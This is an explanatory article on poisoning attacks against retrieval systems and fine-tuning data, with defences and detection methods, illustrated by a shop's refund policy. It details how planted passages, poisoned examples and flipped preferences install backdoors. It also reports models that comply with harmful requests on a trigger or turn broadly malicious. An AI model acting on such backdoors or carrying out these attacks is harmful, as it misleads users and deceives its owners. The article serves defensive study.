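Bi and colleagues also tested a cautious prompt. Against planted pages with apparent corroboration, it lowered Claude Opus 4.8's endorsements from 52% to 33% but GPT-5.6-sol's only from 47% to 43%. Across the ten models, the share of runs in which the agent found independent evidence about the brand rose from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same for crude and well-supported planted pages, yet the agents endorsed the well-supported brands more often, so checking did less to prevent endorsements when the false evidence looked good. The prompt also increased token use by about a quarter.

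The evidence on TrustRAG, a filtering defense, looks contradictory. In the *DenialRAG* study, which used GPT-4o-mini and the Natural Questions dataset, attacks still succeeded 43% to 75% of the time with TrustRAG in place, depending on the attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues used the same model and drew questions from the same dataset, but with TrustRAG, the success rate of attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer fell to between 3% and 6%.

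Two differences probably account for most of the gap. The first is the number of planted texts. The benchmark's high retrieval scores imply that its researchers planted several texts per question. Texts written to support the same wrong answer tend to resemble each other, which helps a method that groups similar passages find them. A single planted passage has no similar planted texts to be grouped with. Dahal and Xiong's results fit this explanation. With five planted passages per HotpotQA question, their version of TrustRAG cut the share of answers containing the attacker's claim from 96% to 32%. With one planted passage, the share stayed at 60%. The second difference is how the studies counted successful attacks. The *DenialRAG* study searched answers for the attacker's wording, while the benchmark used a language model to judge them.

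**Comparison with the model's own knowledge.** AstuteRAG has both the best result in the table, an attack success rate of 8% on GPT-5.2, and some of the worst. It hardly helped DeepSeek-V4-flash, and attacks on GPT-5-mini still succeeded 58% of the time. It isn't clear why the two OpenAI models differ so much.

AstuteRAG would probably protect a private store less well than it did in the test that produced the 8% figure. The test questions were about public facts, and the researchers kept only those that the system answered correctly before the attack. A model that learned even part of the right answer in training can compare it with the planted one. The shop's refund period wasn't in GPT-5.2's training data, so the model can't make that comparison for the jacket question.

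### A vote among five passages

RobustRAG did best on five of the six models, all except GPT-5.2. It gives the model each passage separately so that a planted passage can't influence the answers drawn from the others. In a simple version, the model answers the question five times, once from each passage, and abstains when the passage doesn't contain an answer. The answer with the most votes wins.

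Suppose a customer asks how long the refund period is. The real answer is 30 days, but one of the five retrieved passages is a planted policy that allows only 7.

| The other four passages | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 7 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four state the period | 4 | 1 | 30 days |
| Two state the period, two are about other things | 2 | 1 | 30 days |
| One states the period, three are about other things | 1 | 1 | Tie |
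| None states the period | 0 | 1 | 7 days |

If *g* genuine passages state the right answer and *p* planted ones state the attacker's, the right answer wins only when *g* is greater than *p*. The shop therefore needs to retrieve two passages that state the period to outweigh one planted passage, and one policy page is not enough. The original Natural Questions store has the same problem for most questions, since it usually supplies only one correct text. The shop could have the assistant decline to answer when the counts tie. The attacker then couldn't make the assistant say 7 days, but could still stop customers from learning that the period is 30 days.

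A second planted passage shifts every row by one vote. Dahal and Xiong tested a version of RobustRAG on Llama 3 8B and had another model judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. Among the questions the judge could decide, the endorsement rate on HotpotQA rose from 38% with one planted passage to 71% with five. On Natural Questions, it rose from 23% to 57%.

Voting also works poorly on questions that require facts from more than one passage, such as those in HotpotQA. A model that sees one passage at a time often can't work out the right answer, while the planted passage states a wrong one in full. In the *DenialRAG* study, attacks succeeded against RobustRAG up to 44% of the time on HotpotQA and at most 22% on the other two datasets. A customer's question about whether a sale item bought with a gift card qualifies for a refund may also require facts from more than one passage.

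### Keeping the passage away from the model

A defence can also work earlier, by making the planted passage less likely to reach the model. Many systems already include a reranker, which does some of this. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested rerankers trained only on clean data. The table shows their results for MiniLM, a small reranker, on 500 Natural Questions queries answered by Llama 3 8B.

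| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, variant without access to the retriever | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Update attack | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| Embedded instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% |

In an embedding search, a passage can score well just by containing the wording of the question. A reranker processes the whole passage alongside the question, so it can detect that the inserted question doesn't fit the surrounding text. The researchers also added the question to every candidate passage before reranking, which removed the planted passages' advantage. They then designed new attacks to get past rerankers and recovered much of the lost success.

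The results for ordinary disinformation deserve more attention than they get in the paper. Rerankers work well against text manipulated to rank highly in search, but much less well against plain false prose, such as a normal-looking returns policy with the wrong number in it. Still, the reranker raised the system's accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4% when there was no attack, which is a reason to install one anyway.

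Combining embedding search with keyword search can also block poisoned entries. Thornton planted pairs of documents in a store of 67,941 security questions and answers. The attack could work only if both documents in a pair ranked among the top five results. With embedding search alone, 19 of 50 pairs (38%) did, and with a weighted sum of embedding and keyword scores, none did. Attacks aimed at both kinds of search still succeeded 20% to 44% of the time.

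The abstract of *Semantic Chameleon* recommends this combination as a first line of defence. But in the paper's test on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, the retriever returned both planted documents in all 25 trials, with or without keyword scores. Thornton counts these trials as failed attacks because the documents also turned up for harmless questions, where someone might notice them. That definition is reasonable if the attacker needs to stay hidden, but the documents did reach the model. The way a system combines the two searches also matters. Thornton's system added the scores, so a document had to do reasonably well on both, whereas in the MemoryGraft experiments a match on either was enough.

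An owner can also monitor the retrieval scores and have the system refuse to answer when they look unusual. Dahal and Xiong set such detectors to raise false alarms on about 1% of clean questions. Two of the detectors caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim when one passage was planted per HotpotQA question, but none of 96 when five were planted. A single planted passage probably stands out because it scores well above the genuine ones, while no score stands out when all five passages are planted. TrustRAG had the opposite weakness, so running both might help.

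### What the success rate counts

Most of these studies count an attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's text. Zhurekbay and colleagues use this method, as does *GuardRAG* (2026), an October study of another filtering defence that includes tests on GPT-5. The method is easy to run and repeat, and it can be accurate for short answers from an undefended system. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, its results were within a percentage point of those from a human reading.

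Searching answers for the attacker's claim works much less well as a measure of success when the model has received conflicting passages or has instructions to discuss them. An assistant that tells the customer "one document mentions 7 days, but the official policy is 30" has handled the attack well, but the search counts the answer as a success for the attacker. In Dahal and Xiong's test on HotpotQA, with one planted passage and no defence, 60 of 100 answers contained the attacker's claim, but a model acting as judge found that only 35 endorsed it. With TrustRAG, 60 answers still contained the claim, but the judge found only 11 endorsements, about two thirds fewer.

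The judge gave no clear verdict on 9 of the undefended answers and 10 of the defended ones. When it did give one, it agreed with human readers on 64 of 69 answers. String matching can also overstate attack success. Even with nothing planted, 17% of Llama 3 8B's HotpotQA answers contained the wrong answer that an attacker would have chosen. Poisoning may therefore not account for all of the 44% apparent attack success rate against RobustRAG on HotpotQA.

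A defence can also cause errors of its own, and a single success rate hides them. Dahal and Xiong ran each question four times, with a clean and a poisoned store and with the defence on and off. For the poisoned store, they calculated

N = P − J

Measured by string matching, the TrustRAG defence removed the attacker's answer on 20% of HotpotQA questions with one planted passage. On another 20%, the attacker's answer appeared only after the defence was switched on, so the net reduction was zero. When the researchers read those 40 pairs of answers, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the new errors. The other 14 apparent errors mentioned the attacker's claim in order to question or reject it. The defence therefore produced a net reduction of 10 questions in 100, although it introduced the attacker's answer on 6.

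The tests used versions of the published defences adapted to a common set-up, not exact reproductions, so these numbers shouldn't be used to rank the products. Anyone comparing defences for a real system can still run the same four tests on their own questions.

Refusals cause a different distortion, because an assistant that answers nothing has an attack success rate of zero. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, measured how much of a defence's apparent success came from refusals. The system it tested answered questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The thesis set its hypotheses and thresholds before the first attack. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, left out the correct one and was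 not a refusal.

Under that strict rule, five planted passages per question succeeded on 33 of 150 questions, or 22%. Six of seven combinations of defences then met the thesis's target for attack success. But every combination that checked the finished answer against its cited evidence met it by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on a clean store fell by up to 74 percentage points. The check repeatedly failed to confirm answers but never detected a contradiction between an answer and its evidence. Filtering by provenance, which admitted only documents on an approved list, caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main configuration, but it did not assess the documents' contents either.

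The 22% comes from one system running on one model, with a carefully assembled store, and may not transfer to anything else. The problem with refusals also affects other results. The *DenialRAG* table above gives only success rates, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 with AstuteRAG gave the right answer and how often it gave none. Zhang, Xin and colleagues report accuracy as well. For the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, TrustRAG raised accuracy from 27% to 68%, which is much better evidence that a defence works than a low attack success rate alone. RobustRAG roughly halved the attack's success but raised accuracy only to 43%.

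The choice of questions also affects what a success rate means. *DenialRAG* left out questions the system got wrong before the attack, so its percentages apply only to questions the system could otherwise handle. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, all seven attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer assume that the attacker knows the target question. The exact wording doesn't seem to matter much, since rephrasing the question lowered success by only three to six points. A longer conversation offers more protection. The benchmark's attacks became less effective when a system rewrote each question using the whole dialogue before searching, because the search query no longer resembled the question the attacker had planned for. The shop would gain little from this if most refund questions arrive as a single message.

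Success rates can't capture a slanted selection of true statements, which is also hard to defend against. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that fact-checking and comparisons between documents rely on the planted text containing a checkable error. If someone fills the shop's vector store with accurate complaints about one jacket maker, a filter has no false sentence to remove, and a vote among the passages would favour the attacker.

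## How does poisoned fine-tuning data change a model?

Poisoned fine-tuning examples, unlike poisoned entries in a vector store, still affect the model after the owner deletes them. Suppose the shop trains its assistant on 5,000 past conversations, and a contractor who helps prepare them slips in 60 where staff tell customers that one brand of jacket has a 7-day refund period. If the shop deleted all 5,000 conversations after training, the assistant would still quote 7 days for that brand.

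### How a few examples shift the weights

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower a quantity called the loss. For one example with request x and answer y, it is

loss = −ln π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. If that probability is 2%, the loss is 3.9. If it is 98%, the loss is 0.02. For each weight, the training algorithm works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight the helpful way. Unlikely answers produce large movements. A conversation about delivery times that the model would have answered in much the same words hardly changes anything, whereas the first few 7-day answers change a good deal.

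A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how the behaviour becomes conditional. Let the probability of quoting 7 days be

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where t is 1 if the customer mentions the jacket brand and 0 otherwise. At the start, *a* is −4 and *b* is 0, so p is 1.8% for everyone. A poisoned example pushes both weights up, in proportion to 1 − p. An ordinary refund example, with 30 days and no mention of the brand, pushes *a* down in proportion to p and leaves *b* alone, because t is 0. So when *a* starts to rise and the assistant begins quoting 7 days to everybody, the ordinary examples push it back. They don't push *b* back. If training ends with *a* at −4 and *b* at 8, customers who mention the brand hear 7 days 98.2% of the time, and everyone else still hears it 1.8% of the time.

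Ten times as many ordinary examples would hold *a* down more firmly but would not lower *b*. Only genuine conversations that mention the brand and quote 30 days would lower *b*, so the attack is easier if the brand is rare in the shop's records. A contractor could also delete those conversations to make the brand rare. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* notes that almost all the research covers inserted or substituted text, and that poisoning by deletion needs more study.

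A real model has billions of weights and no single one for a jacket brand, so clean examples interfere with a backdoor to some extent. But the same basic idea may still hold. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that poisoned examples all push the weights towards one behaviour, while most clean examples push in unrelated directions and so cancel little of that push. This is a hypothesis to explain the paper's results from preference training.

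### The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two models, Meta's open Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, through OpenAI's service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their main backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Each training set contained ordinary requests, harmful requests with the trigger that were answered, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger that were refused. The refusals teach the model when not to misbehave, as the ordinary refund examples do in the toy model.

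For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate hardly changed when the researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The clearest counts come from a second backdoor, which made GPT-3.5 answer in German when the trigger appeared. Its success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set but 0.09% of the largest. For the largest set, the researchers ran most settings only once because of the cost.

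Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Llama results:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−c), with c = 0.86^β

Here n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, c shrinks towards zero and n^(−c) approaches 1, whatever the size of the set. The formula gives an 80% success rate at about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas could fit the data similarly well. The matching formula for GPT-3.5 predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, but they observed it at 50 to 90, so I would trust these formulas for the trend but not for the number of examples needed.

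The owner's training settings made more difference than the amount of clean data. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. With 1,000 examples on GPT-3.5, cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered on Llama, where the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the set. Training software normally shuffles the examples, so an attacker gets this spread without any effort. Training on 100,000 clean examples after all the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero. When the poisoned examples all came last, about 100 were enough at a constant learning rate, but they had little effect if the rate fell towards zero by the end.

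### Why ordinary tests miss the change

Souly and colleagues closely examined one Llama model whose training set had 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. When a request contained a phrase that resembled the trigger, the model behaved normally 93% of the time. They also ran standard tests of ability and XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful.

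| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned on clean data | Fine-tuned on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct answers | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct answers | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct answers | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model scored higher on ability than the cleanly tuned one, so an owner who compared the two would find nothing suspicious. Both did much worse than the original model, partly because the training data had no multiple-choice questions and the models struggled to answer with a letter. An owner who compared the poisoned model with the original would see this drop and reasonably blame fine-tuning. The common claim that a backdoor leaves other behaviour unchanged is therefore true here only relative to another fine-tuned model. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so the ten-point difference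 in refusals could be chance.

These experiments leave some large gaps for an owner like the shop. They tested whether poisoned data could make a model comply with harmful requests or switch languages, but not whether it could make a model state a specific false fact or change an agent's actions. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours might need more data. The researchers inserted the poisoned examples themselves, so the results don't show whether a person reviewing the set would have noticed them. Both models are also old now.

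The study also didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic later training. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained two poisoned GPT-3.5 models to answer in English even when the question was in German. About 100 such examples cut the success rate below 30%. But unlike a real owner, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct.

### Do larger models learn poisoned behaviour faster?

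In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The 25 to 100 poisoned examples are about the range in which Souly and colleagues saw backdoors start to work. Because every training set was the same size, the study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share.

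The researchers scored each model's bad behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted its score before training to get the increase. Based on their regression results, the next table shows how much larger the increase is expected to be in a model ten times the size, after five passes through the data. These figures assume that the researchers used the natural logarithm of model size.

| Behaviour in the poisoned examples | Extra score for a model ten times larger | p-value |
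|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Hostility towards one politician | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code when a trigger is present | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models picked up the first two behaviours faster. The third is the only backdoor, and its trend could be due to chance, so the paper's main claim, that larger models are significantly more susceptible, has the least support for the kind of attack that is hardest to notice. The first two also don't need an outside attacker, because training on the examples has the same effect whatever anyone intended. The harmful-requests set represents an owner who wants to remove a model's refusals, and the political set represents a company that collects news articles carelessly.

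In Google's Gemma-2 series, by contrast, larger versions seemed to learn less of the bad behaviour. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal is real at 96% for harmful requests, over 99.9% for political hostility and 64% for the code backdoor, after correcting for having singled out the series. They can't tell whether the large versions are unusually robust or the small ones unusually weak, although the 2-billion-weight version was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Without Gemma-2, all three trends become statistically significant, but excluding the one series that doesn't fit after seeing its results is not a very strong test.

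### Flipped preferences

A rater can poison a model without writing a word of training text. If the developer uses a reward model, it gives each answer a score r and predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the 30-day answer scores 3 and the 7-day answer scores 1, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that a rater will prefer the 30-day answer. If a rater picks the 7-day answer whenever the jacket brand comes up, the reward model has to score that answer higher for that brand to fit those choices. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers.

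Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, showed that poisoned preference data could install a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests. *GREAT* (2025) lists this among several attacks that worked when as little as 1% to 5% of the preference data was poisoned. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on preference pairs. This removes one of the steps where the poison could lose its effect.

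Flipping a small share of preference pairs can change which answers a model favours without changing what it writes to the same extent. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs. After DPO, two models favoured the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. On new prompts, they produced the attacker's kind of answer much less reliably. This is probably because DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, and an answer can move up the ranking while the model remains unlikely to write it.

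Most developers run supervised fine-tuning, then preference training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned either stage or both. Their fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) created a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. Clean preference training then brought that rate close to zero. The table shows success rates after both stages for Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, with DPO as the second stage.

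| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a fine-tuning backdoor without removing it. Their evidence is stronger for preference training with a reward model than for DPO. With a reward model, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect, but doing both succeeded on all but the smallest model. They also argue that each attacker looks negligible in isolation, which is overstated for DPO, where an attacker who controlled 2% of the pairs succeeded alone. Their comparison between putting the "same" amount of poisoned data in one stage and splitting it across two is also loose, because 0.5% of the refusals is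 about 23 examples and the preference percentages refer to a different dataset.

This should not reassure the shop much, because it would normally fine-tune a model that has already been through preference training. Its own examples would come last, so no clean training stage would follow to suppress a backdoor.

Preference training can also produce unwanted traits without any poisoning. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a chosen trait by rewriting about 5% of the preference data and about 5% of the fine-tuning answers. They didn't alter any data for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, because ordinary DPO already produced it. An owner who notices such a trait therefore can't assume that somebody planted it.

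### Votes from ordinary users

A customer who can only type questions and click thumbs-up has less power than a hired rater, since the model writes all the answers. Hillel and colleagues tested whether such a user could still teach a model something false. Their simulated attacker got the model to produce a false claim some of the time and upvoted it whenever it appeared. The operator later trained the model on the votes. The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an older open model, and 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them from the attacker.

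When the researchers asked about an invented animal and offered two answers, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time after it, depending on the version of the attack. The number of malicious votes again seemed to matter more than their share. For false financial news, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time with 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% with no poisoning.

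But customers rarely get two answers to choose from. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal and the false news, the model went back to what it had learned in pretraining. With 5,000 malicious votes in a set of 10,000, it repeated false content in only 16% of answers. But it wrote the insecure code pattern in 60% of open-ended solutions after just 200 malicious votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. If so, voters would find it hard to teach the shop's assistant an invented refund period, but easier to make it ruder or more careless.

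The result also depends on the training method. The figures above come from a method that learns from single up or down votes. With DPO, the false choice appeared in 11% of two-answer tests and 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to the earlier ones, which overstates the similarity.

### Harm from harmless-looking examples

Someone who knew the refund policy could catch the error in the contractor's 60 conversations, but the answers in other poisoned examples contain nothing visibly wrong. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) trained models on answers that contained no harmful content. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing a trigger with a bare expression of agreement. Beyond about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights wrote harmful answers to new requests that contained the trigger, in up to about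 80% of tests. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed and then stopped. A reviewer who read the requests as well as the answers could have noticed that the requests were harmful.

Poisoned examples can lack even that clue. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), they resembled ordinary examples on the same subject, and most of the filters tested found none of them.

Bad effects can also spread far beyond the subject of the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and without comment. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious or extreme answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The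 rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

In their control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Since the insecure code was identical, the difference must lie in what it implied about the assistant. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the malicious intent implied by giving users flawed code without telling them, and becomes more malicious in general. They cite another team's finding that this kind of training strengthens an internal "toxic persona" feature, which later becomes active on unrelated questions.

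Emergent misalignment can also be made conditional, and the researchers trained versions that gave the bad answers only when a trigger was present. But it seems to need far more bad data than a simple backdoor. According to research that Betley and colleagues cite, insecure examples had to make up at least 75% of the training set, and a small amount of later training on harmless examples greatly reduced the effect. A contractor with 60 of the 5,000 conversations therefore probably couldn't cause it. A supplier who sold the shop the entire set could, and so could the shop itself, by training on records from a team that habitually misled customers.

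A model can pick up traits from training data that has no visible connection to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, took a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 on the rest. The fresh model gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of models trained on numbers from aligned copies. Training on a misaligned model's worked solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered to remove wrong answers and any sign of misalignment, led to a rate of about 8%.

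Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. It concerns two models, a teacher and a student, that start with the same weights. The teacher changes slightly through training, and the student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs on the student's training data. The outputs then differ by Jd, and the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

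d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The data affects J, but the overlap is a square, so it can't be negative whatever the data is about. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction unless the overlap is exactly zero, which is rare. The theorem covers only one small step, and real fine-tuning takes many.

A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer holds. Consistent with this, traits passed in the experiments between copies of the same model and between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, but not reliably between other pairs. An attacker would therefore need to know which model the shop planned to tune and supply data written by a corrupted copy of it. When the researchers placed such data in a model's input without training on it, the trait did not pass. Numbers that could corrupt a model through fine-tuning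 would probably do nothing in a vector store.

### When the retriever is the model that learns

Owners also fine-tune the models in retrieval systems, such as embedding models, which typically learn from pairs of matching questions and passages. Training moves the embeddings in each pair closer together and pushes unrelated ones apart. An attacker who can add pairs to the training set can teach the model to match questions that have a certain feature with a passage the attacker chose.

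In the earlier example, the jacket question had the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the store also holds a misleading page at (0.6, −0.8). The page's similarity to the question is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so no customer sees it. Now suppose poisoned training moves refund questions that mention one brand to (0.8, −0.6) and leaves all other embeddings unchanged.

| Stored text | Question without the brand | Question with the brand |
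|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | 0.96 | 0 |
| How to exchange a faulty item | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Opening hours | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Misleading page | 0 | 0.96 |

With *k* = 2, a query that mentions the brand now retrieves the misleading page and the exchange page, but not the real policy. The language model is unchanged, and the misleading page needs no unusual wording. It could even be a genuine but outdated page, in which case the attacker wouldn't have to write to the store.

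Removing the misleading page would stop the false answer, but the embedding model would still map those questions to the wrong part of the store, away from the real policy. Anyone who later placed another misleading page there would bring the false answer back. To fix this, the shop would have to replace the embedding model and recompute every embedding in the store, because embeddings from different models can't be compared.

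## Can poisoned fine-tuning be detected?

The shop can check for the contractor's 60 false conversations in the data before training, during the training run, in the finished model and in the answers customers receive. Only the first check happens while the poison is still text that someone can read and delete.

### Screening the examples

Some filters look for odd words in the requests. ONION, an older method, removes one word at a time and checks whether the sentence becomes more natural, which would suggest that the word was a planted trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ONION caught every example with a rare-word trigger but also flagged 59% to 85% of the clean examples. ONION would be even less useful against a brand-name trigger in a shop's records, because a brand name isn't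 an odd word there.

Their own method examines the answers. An attacker who wants one behaviour has to demonstrate it repeatedly, so poisoned answers tend to resemble each other, while clean answers vary with the requests. A small reference model answers every request. Software then splits each answer in the training set into sentences and counts the two-word sequences that each sentence shares with the reference answer. An answer counts as suspicious if any of its sentences shares too few. The software groups the suspicious answers by their wording, giving more weight to words that are rare in the training set. It treats the group whose answers differ most from one another as clean and deletes the other groups.

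Chen and colleagues tested the method on two sets of Chinese–English translations and one set of questions and answers, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. It caught 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 0.0% of the clean ones. Filtering reduced the attacks' success rate on Llama 2 7B from 80%–99% to 0%.

The method did worse in some other tests in the paper. In a sample of 10,000 translations with 1% poisoned, it caught only 65% of the examples with rare-word triggers and missed about 35 examples. On sets with no poison, it wrongly flagged 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the examples. This happens because the method treats every group but one as poisoned, so it tends to delete clean examples when there is no poison. If the method deleted 470 of the shop's 5,000 conversations, the shop couldn't conclude that anyone had attacked it.

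The tests also suited the method because the poisoned answers repeated set phrases, and because a translation has close to one right answer, so a small model provides a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers are harder to compare. A reference model with no information about the shop's policy would give answers that differ from the 30-day conversations as often as from the 7-day ones.

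A language model can also screen the examples. For *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits*, researchers wrote conversations in which an assistant encouraged political violence on behalf of one politician, and mixed them into ordinary chats. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When about 3% of the mixture was poisoned, three conversations got the top score and one of them was poisoned, so a person would have had to read only three to find it. But that poison was blatant, whereas a polite message giving a jacket a 7-day refund period would not look concerning unless the screening model had the shop's policy to compare it with. Supplying the policy takes little effort and would probably expose most of the 60 conversations.

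No screening method catches all poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned data that survived all 11 dataset-level defences tested, and recommends examining the trained model as well.

### What a 90% filter leaves behind

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 examples in a training set are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean examples.

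| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Kept | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Only about 8% of the flagged examples are poisoned. This hardly matters if the owner deletes everything flagged, because that removes only 1% of the clean data. It matters more if the owner wants to know whether an attack took place. A clean set would produce about 1,000 flags, give or take about 30 by chance. The extra 89 would stand out if the owner knew that the false-alarm rate was exactly 1%, but the rates in Chen and colleagues' tests on clean data ranged from 0.04% to 9.4%. Somebody therefore has to read the flagged examples, which takes about 18 hours at a minute each.

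The ten remaining poisoned examples are only 0.01% of the data, but their number matters more than their share. For a set of this size, Souly and colleagues' formula for Llama gives an attack success rate of 86% with 100 poisoned examples and about 7% with ten. Their GPT-3.5 backdoor needed at least 50. Ten are therefore probably too few for a backdoor of that kind.

Ten poisoned examples could still be enough to do harm, though. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites research in which ten examples, combined with harmless data, were enough to make a model answer harmful requests. An attacker who expected the filter could also plant 1,000 examples and have 100 left. The examples a filter misses are rarely random, and if the ten that got through had something in common, an attacker who wrote only examples of that sort might lose very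 few.

### Signals during training

Examples that teach the same behaviour should change the model's weights in similar directions. GraCeFul calculates how each example would change the model's final layer, groups examples with similar effects and treats the smaller group as poisoned. Chen and colleagues tested it against their own competing method, so they had less reason to make GraCeFul perform well. In their comparison, it caught between 34% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of clean translations and 17% to 21% of clean question-and-answer examples.

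The average loss, which owners usually watch during training, is much less informative. If the 60 poisoned conversations started with a loss of 3.9 and the other 4,940 with a loss of 1, the average would start at 1.035 instead of 1. It would then fall as the model learned the false policy, just as it does when a model learns a true one.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

An ordinary test can reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. Suppose one customer message in 1,000 mentions the jacket brand, and the shop tests the finished assistant on 500 typical messages. The chance that at least one mentions the brand is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, and a single wrong answer among 500 would look like an ordinary mistake. If the trigger is a phrase that no customer would type by accident, testing more typical messages doesn't help.

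General ability tests don't reveal much either. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of that of cleanly tuned models. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, changed by up to 10% for some backdoors, and the researchers suggest using that test as a warning sign. But they compared each poisoned model with one trained on the same data minus the poison, which an owner could build only if they already knew which examples to remove.

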